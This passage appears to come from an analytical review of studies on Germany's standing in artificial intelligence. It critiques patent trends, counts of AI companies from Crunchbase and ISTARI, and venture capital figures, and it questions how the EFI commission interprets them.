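The rise in generative AI is the weaker of these two objections. The numbers are small, at no more than 160 a year worldwide, and a new field can grow during a general downturn. Weber and colleagues also used only five search terms for generative AI patents, compared with twelve for papers, and counted generative adversarial networks only if the text also mentioned artificial intelligence. These networks were the largest category at the time. WIPO counted 2,370 patent families on them published in 2023, compared with 881 on large language models.

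Data on research spending and on patents in general also fit the pandemic explanation poorly. German spending on research and development fell from €110.0 billion in 2019 to €106.6 billion in 2020, then rose to €113.2 billion in 2021 and €121.4 billion in 2022, according to the Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation's *Daten und Fakten zum deutschen Forschungs- und Innovationssystem* (2026). Because of the delay between research and filing, the dip in 2020 could have reduced applications in 2021, but it probably would not have caused a decline that lasted through 2022.

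Patenting in general did not fall either. The EPO (2026) received 188,809 applications in all fields in 2021, 193,627 in 2022 and 199,452 in 2023. Many of these reached the EPO a year or more after the first filing, so the later totals include many inventions from the pandemic years. In computer technology, a field that includes much of AI, published applications with effect in Germany rose from 15,593 in 2021 to 17,659 in 2023, according to *Analyse Digitaltechnologien* (2026) by the German Patent and Trade Mark Office (DPMA). Given the 18-month delay before publication, those published in 2023 mostly date from mid-2021 to mid-2022.

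Missing data are not a convincing explanation either. Applications first filed in December 2022 were due for publication in June 2024, half a year before the release of the Patstat edition that Weber and colleagues used. A few late records could be missing for 2022, but not for 2021.

A slowdown in AI itself after years of very rapid growth seems more likely. The EPO's *Insight into computer technologies* describes a similar pattern for neural networks, which account for more than half of the AI applications the office receives. The number of neural network applications grew strongly until 2022, levelled off and picked up again in 2025. The pandemic may still have contributed to the especially steep fall in China, but the study has no evidence to separate the effect of restrictions from other changes in how Chinese companies file.

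### Patents since 2022

The study's data end in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they miss the surge in generative AI patents that followed. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts about 14,000 newly published generative AI patent families in 2023 and almost 38,000 in 2025. Germany ranked sixth in the world, behind China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and India, and first in Europe. Its output grew 3.4-fold between 2023 and 2025, compared with 2.7-fold for the world and 3.7-fold for the United States.

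Germany's sixth place in the WIPO ranking is not a decline from its fifth place in the AIT/ISI study, because WIPO covers only generative AI, assigns patents by the inventors' location and includes inventions filed in a single country. Only about 9% of the patent families published in 2025 had been published in two or more jurisdictions. A single company can also change the ranking. Japan rose to third place largely because of SoftBank, a technology investor with almost 3,000 patent families.

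The EPO's figures cover AI as a whole and are less favourable to Germany. In 2025 Germany still filed the most AI applications of any European country, but its total fell by 1.1%. Applications from France rose by 19.0%, from the United States by 26.4% and from the United Kingdom by 28.8%.

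## Companies, startups and venture capital

Patent counts capture young software companies much less well than large industrial ones. The two studies that EFI published in February 2026 count AI companies directly, which should fill that gap, but their totals for Germany differ widely, at 1,980 and 11,570.

### AI companies in Crunchbase

Weber and colleagues took the lower figure from Crunchbase, a commercial database started in San Francisco in 2007 to give investors information on start-ups. They had planned to use a second company database, Orbis, but a test suggested that it would add nothing. In February 2025 they selected every company in Crunchbase's "Artificial Intelligence" industry group and checked a sample of the business descriptions. The group includes language-model developers such as France's Mistral AI, start-ups that build products on other companies' models, and established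 software companies such as SAP that add AI to their programs.

| Country or bloc | AI companies | Generative AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21,719 | 1,031 |
| EU-27 | 9,709 | 280 |
| China | 4,500 | no data |
| India | 4,286 | 141 |
| United Kingdom | 3,985 | 151 |
| Canada | 2,318 | 76 |
| Japan | 2,302 | 115 |
| Germany | 1,980 | 62 |
| France | 1,441 | 53 |
| Israel | 1,276 | 36 |

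Weber and colleagues rank Germany eighth, but they count the EU as a country. Among individual countries, Germany is seventh, the rank EFI (2026) gives in its annual report. Weber and colleagues also count the EU when they rank Germany seventh for generative AI. Germany is sixth among the individual countries with data, but China, for which data are missing, would probably rank above it.

Weber and colleagues took China's count of 4,500 companies from a figure its industry ministry gave for April 2024. Crunchbase listed only 2,128 Chinese companies, which they considered too low because the database covers the Chinese market incompletely. Germany ranks seventh with either Chinese figure, but they corrected only China's count. If Crunchbase misses South Korean companies to the same extent, South Korea's count would rise from 1,103 to about 2,330 and overtake Germany's. Weber and colleagues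 also suspect that Crunchbase, as an American database, over-represents American companies.

The study's world total of 47,723 AI companies must be wrong, because the ten entries in its chart add up to 52,397. The entries add up to exactly 47,723 if one restores Crunchbase's own figure for China and leaves out Japan. The "world total" is probably an incomplete sum of the same ten entries, and it cannot be used to calculate Germany's share of the world's AI companies.

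About 31% of the German AI companies in Crunchbase, or roughly 620, were at most five years old, compared with 28% in the EU, 31% in the United Kingdom and 33% in the United States. Applied AI, a German initiative that Weber and colleagues cite, counted 687 German AI start-ups in 2024, 35% more than a year earlier, with 209 in Berlin and 139 in Munich. Its count is close to the Crunchbase figure, which suggests that Crunchbase covers young German AI companies fairly well.

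Crunchbase is less useful for identifying the leading companies. Its ranking combines funding, links to other entries in the database and recent page views. The top three German companies are Helsing (military software), DeepL (translation) and Siemens. Helsing ranks 179th in the database, far behind the Spanish brain-implant developer INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, which ranks 32nd. The AI industry group is evidently loose, since its ten leading American companies include Polymarket, a site for betting on future events.

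### AI organisations on the web

Kinne (2026), in *ISTARI Insights Report*, obtained the higher figure from website text. His firm, ISTARI.AI in Mannheim, has an index of about 40 million organisations worldwide. About 95% are companies, and the rest include universities, associations and public authorities. From this index, the study covers the 9.1 million active organisations in five countries, including 2,007,419 in Germany.

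A program first collects the text of the organisations' websites, then picks out the sites with a high density of AI keywords. In Germany, 24,307 organisations, or 1.21%, passed this test.

Many of these organisations only report on AI or have a chatbot on their website. Kinne therefore drew a sample and had AI agents examine each organisation in it, using sources such as annual reports, company registers and news as well as websites. The agents sorted the organisations into three groups. AI-native organisations base their business mainly or wholly on AI. AI-integrating organisations build AI into existing products or services, as a maker of surveillance cameras might. Kinne excluded the third group, which merely use AI or write about it.

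Finally, he applied the sample proportions to all the keyword hits. In Germany, 48% of the hits qualified, which gives 11,570 AI organisations, 2,333 of them AI-native and 9,237 AI-integrating. The table shows the results beside Crunchbase's own counts. The percentages are shares of all the organisations analysed in each country.

| Country | Organisations analysed | AI organisations | AI-native | Crunchbase |
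|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,224,275 | 34,076 (0.81%) | 8,762 (0.21%) | 21,719 |
| Germany | 2,007,419 | 11,570 (0.58%) | 2,333 (0.12%) | 1,980 |
| United Kingdom | 1,215,469 | 11,532 (0.95%) | 1,956 (0.16%) | 3,985 |
| China | 1,055,574 | 4,116 (0.39%) | 1,429 (0.14%) | 2,128 |
| France | 603,167 | 3,718 (0.62%) | 794 (0.13%) | 1,441 |

Germany has the lowest share of AI-native organisations, but its gap with France and China may be due to chance. Kinne gives neither the sample size nor a margin of error. If the sample were 400 German hits, for example, the true number of AI-native organisations could be between about 1,600 and 3,000, or 0.08 to 0.15% of all organisations. If the American sample were the same size, the gap between Germany and the United States would still be too large to be due to chance.

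Kinne also describes Germany and France as countries where existing businesses integrate AI particularly strongly, but his figures for the United Kingdom contradict this. AI-integrating organisations make up 0.79% of all organisations in the United Kingdom, compared with 0.46% in Germany and 0.48% in France. They also make up a larger share of AI organisations in the United Kingdom (83%) than in Germany (80%) or France (79%).

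### Why the two counts differ

ISTARI's figure for Germany is almost six times Crunchbase's, partly because their definitions differ. An established engineering company that adds image recognition to its machines has little reason to appear under AI in an investor database, but it probably advertises the feature on its website. ISTARI also counts organisations that are not companies, although these made up less than 6% of the German keyword hits.

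Definitions don't fully explain the gap between the two counts, because the ratio between them varies widely by country. ISTARI's count is 1.6 times Crunchbase's in the United States, 1.9 times in China, 2.6 times in France, 2.9 times in the United Kingdom and 5.8 times in Germany. The most likely reason is that ISTARI's index covers Germany, its home country, best. The index contains half as many German organisations as American ones, although the United States has four times the population, and more than three times as many German organisations as French ones. Taken literally, ISTARI's AI count would mean that Germany has more AI organisations per head than the United States. Kinne warns in a footnote that the availability of digital company data varies by region and affects absolute numbers.

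ISTARI's count of AI-native organisations in Germany is close to Crunchbase's count of companies, but probably by coincidence. In the other four countries, Crunchbase's count is 1.5 to 2.5 times ISTARI's.

ISTARI's percentages are safer for comparing countries than its absolute numbers, though uneven coverage can distort them too. Where the index covers a country more completely, it includes more small businesses, such as hairdressers and bakeries, which lower the share of AI organisations. Germany's low share could therefore partly result from good coverage. Still, Germany is behind the United Kingdom and the United States by number in Crunchbase and by share in ISTARI.

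Kinne gives a generous assessment of his own firm's method. He credits the founders of ISTARI.AI with laying the foundations of the field and writes that the approach might revolutionise innovation research. He is an author of all nine works in the reference list. Some of them appeared in peer-reviewed journals, which supports the general approach, but he reports no error rate for the agents that classified the AI organisations.

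The study also contains none of the data named in its subtitle on the founding and closure of companies, start-up activity in the German states and venture capital. It therefore cannot show whether Germany is gaining or losing AI companies.

### Venture capital

A count of companies gives a start-up with five employees the same weight as OpenAI. Venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in return for shares, better indicates how quickly those companies can grow.

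Weber and colleagues used data from OECD.AI, an online observatory run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The data come from Preqin, a financial data company whose staff search official records, press releases, news and websites for investments. The OECD uses keywords to identify the AI companies among the recipients. It says its latest analysis covers more than 33,000 AI firms from 2012 to 2025. Unannounced investments are likely to be missing.

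In 2024, AI start-ups in the United States received far more investment than those in any other country. Among the European countries that Weber and colleagues selected for comparison, AI start-ups in the United Kingdom received the most, followed by those in Germany and Sweden. Investment in the Netherlands, Austria, Finland and Estonia was low. Because the chart shows only selected countries, Germany may not have been second in Europe as a whole.

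The study shows the OECD amounts only in charts. A bank newsletter, MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), reproduces the OECD's totals for 2012 to 2024:

| Country or bloc | AI venture capital, 2012–2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | $598 billion |
| China | $276 billion |
| EU | $73 billion |
| United Kingdom | $39 billion |
| Canada | $20 billion |
| Japan | $12 billion |

Weber and colleagues cite a broader measure from Stanford's AI Index, private investment in AI including venture capital. In 2024, this investment totaled about $2 billion in Germany, $12 billion in Europe without the United Kingdom and $109 billion in the United States. American investment was about 55 times German investment, although the American economy is about six times as large.

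They also quote an estimate by Applied AI that German AI start-ups raised $1.2 billion in 2023, an average of $1.7 million each. This average is too low, because it divides the money raised in 2023 by the number of start-ups in 2024. Applied AI's growth rate of 35% implies about 510 start-ups in 2023, which gives an average of about $2.4 million. That is still very little for a company that wants to train large models.

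Global venture capital investment in AI has since risen sharply. According to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026), AI firms received $258.7 billion in 2025, or 61% of all venture capital, up from 30% in 2022. Firms that provide computing infrastructure and hosting received $109.3 billion of this, so a large part of the boom is in data centres. Investors based in the United States supplied $124 billion and those in the United Kingdom $20.7 billion. These amounts are grouped by the investor's location, so an American fund's investment in a Munich start-up would count as American.

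According to the OECD analysis cited in *Europe falls behind in the global race for AI venture capital* (Szczepanski, 2026), the EU as a whole attracted barely as much AI venture capital as the United Kingdom in 2025. Over the period from 2012 to 2024, it attracted almost twice as much. The EU has therefore probably lost ground to the United Kingdom, if both comparisons assign investments to countries in the same way.

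### The fall after 2021

Venture capital for American AI companies rose steeply until 2021 and then slumped. Other countries had smaller or slightly later declines. Weber and colleagues suggest that the pandemic caused both these declines and the fall in AI patents.

The timing makes this unlikely. The pandemic began in early 2020, but investment kept rising that year, peaked in 2021, and fell as governments were lifting their restrictions.

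Interest rates fit the timing better. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% in 2023. Higher rates make safe investments more attractive and reduce the present value of profits that a start-up might earn in ten years. Cheesley (2026), in *Venture Capital Seen Heating Up Globally In 2026, Driven By AI*, summarises a Preqin report that lists lower interest rates among the reasons for the recovery in 2025. The same report describes 2021 as a standout year for exits, the sales and stock market listings through which investors get their money back.

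This evidence is indirect, since it concerns venture capital in general and the recovery more than the fall. The pandemic may also have contributed to the peak, because central banks kept interest rates low in 2020 and 2021 partly in response to it. The fall would then have been a return to more normal conditions.

### From research to products

Weber and colleagues summarize their findings in a list of Germany's strengths and weaknesses in AI, based on their own counts, a 2024 OECD report on AI in Germany, press articles and a June 2025 workshop with more than ten experts. The strengths include basic research, large industrial companies that drive AI development, and an active start-up scene. The weaknesses include a lack of computing power, too little venture capital for growing companies, no technology giants with money to invest, poor access to training data, and the slow transfer of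 research into products.

The last of these weaknesses, transfer, has the least evidence. Weber and colleagues concede that there are no scientific studies of transfer in AI, only surveys such as one by the KI-Bundesverband, an association of AI companies. They also cite a 2023 estimate that 40% of German AI start-ups came out of research institutions, which suggests that at least some research is transferred this way.

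In the short version of its 2026 report, the commission says Germany's weakness in AI lies less in research than in development and application. The AI chapter describes Germany and the EU as strong in research, mediocre in patented inventions and comparatively poor at developing innovative products. The commission bases this on counts of German papers and transnational patent applications, both taken from the AIT/ISI study, and on its own count of nine notable German models from 2023 to 2025.

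The number of notable models is a questionable measure of products. EFI calls it an indicator close to the market, but adds that Germany's notable models come mainly from research institutions, often with American partners such as Google. The German companies with notable models are DeepL, deepset and Bosch. Counts also differ between analyses of the same database. EFI counts 11 French models and nine German ones, while Weber and colleagues had found 31 and eight for 2022 to 2024. They nevertheless list Germany's participation in notable models as a strength.

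According to EFI's annual report, about 90% of the patent citations of German AI papers come from applicants abroad, compared with roughly 70% in biotechnology, mechanical engineering and aerospace. EFI infers that much of the economic return also goes abroad. But German applicants file only about 5.5% of transnational AI patent applications, so if all applicants were equally likely to cite German papers, about 94.5% of the citations would come from abroad. German applicants therefore seem to use German research more than their share of applications would suggest, and the high foreign share mainly reflects how few AI patents Germany has. EFI notes that the foreign share tends to be even higher for France and the United Kingdom.

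EFI uses the Crunchbase count to compare companies and places Germany in the middle of the international field. It names two obstacles to growth. Differing national rules make it expensive for a start-up to expand within the EU, and German tax law can require employees to pay tax on shares in their company before selling them.

Money and computing power are further obstacles. EFI cites an estimate that AI-related spending on research, data and equipment in Germany was about €20 billion in 2023, or 0.53% of GDP, compared with 0.75% in the EU and 1.22% in the United States. Germany's publicly documented large data centres had the capacity of about 26,000 H100 chips, a widely used Nvidia processor for AI. Most of this capacity is publicly owned, and EU state aid rules allow companies to use it only for early-stage work, before commercial competition begins. The underlying data cover only 10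 to 20% of the world's large data centres, so they are better for comparing countries than for measuring any one country's total capacity.

The figures on the use of AI are more favourable to Germany. EFI cites surveys by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, in which 26.0% of German companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 11.6% in 2023. Germany ranked eighth in the EU, well behind Denmark at 42.0%, but above the EU average for small, medium-sized and large companies alike. The surveys do not distinguish a company that occasionally uses a chatbot from one that has rebuilt its production around AI. They also exclude the United States and China, the countries EFI mainly has in mind when it says Germany lags in putting AI to use.
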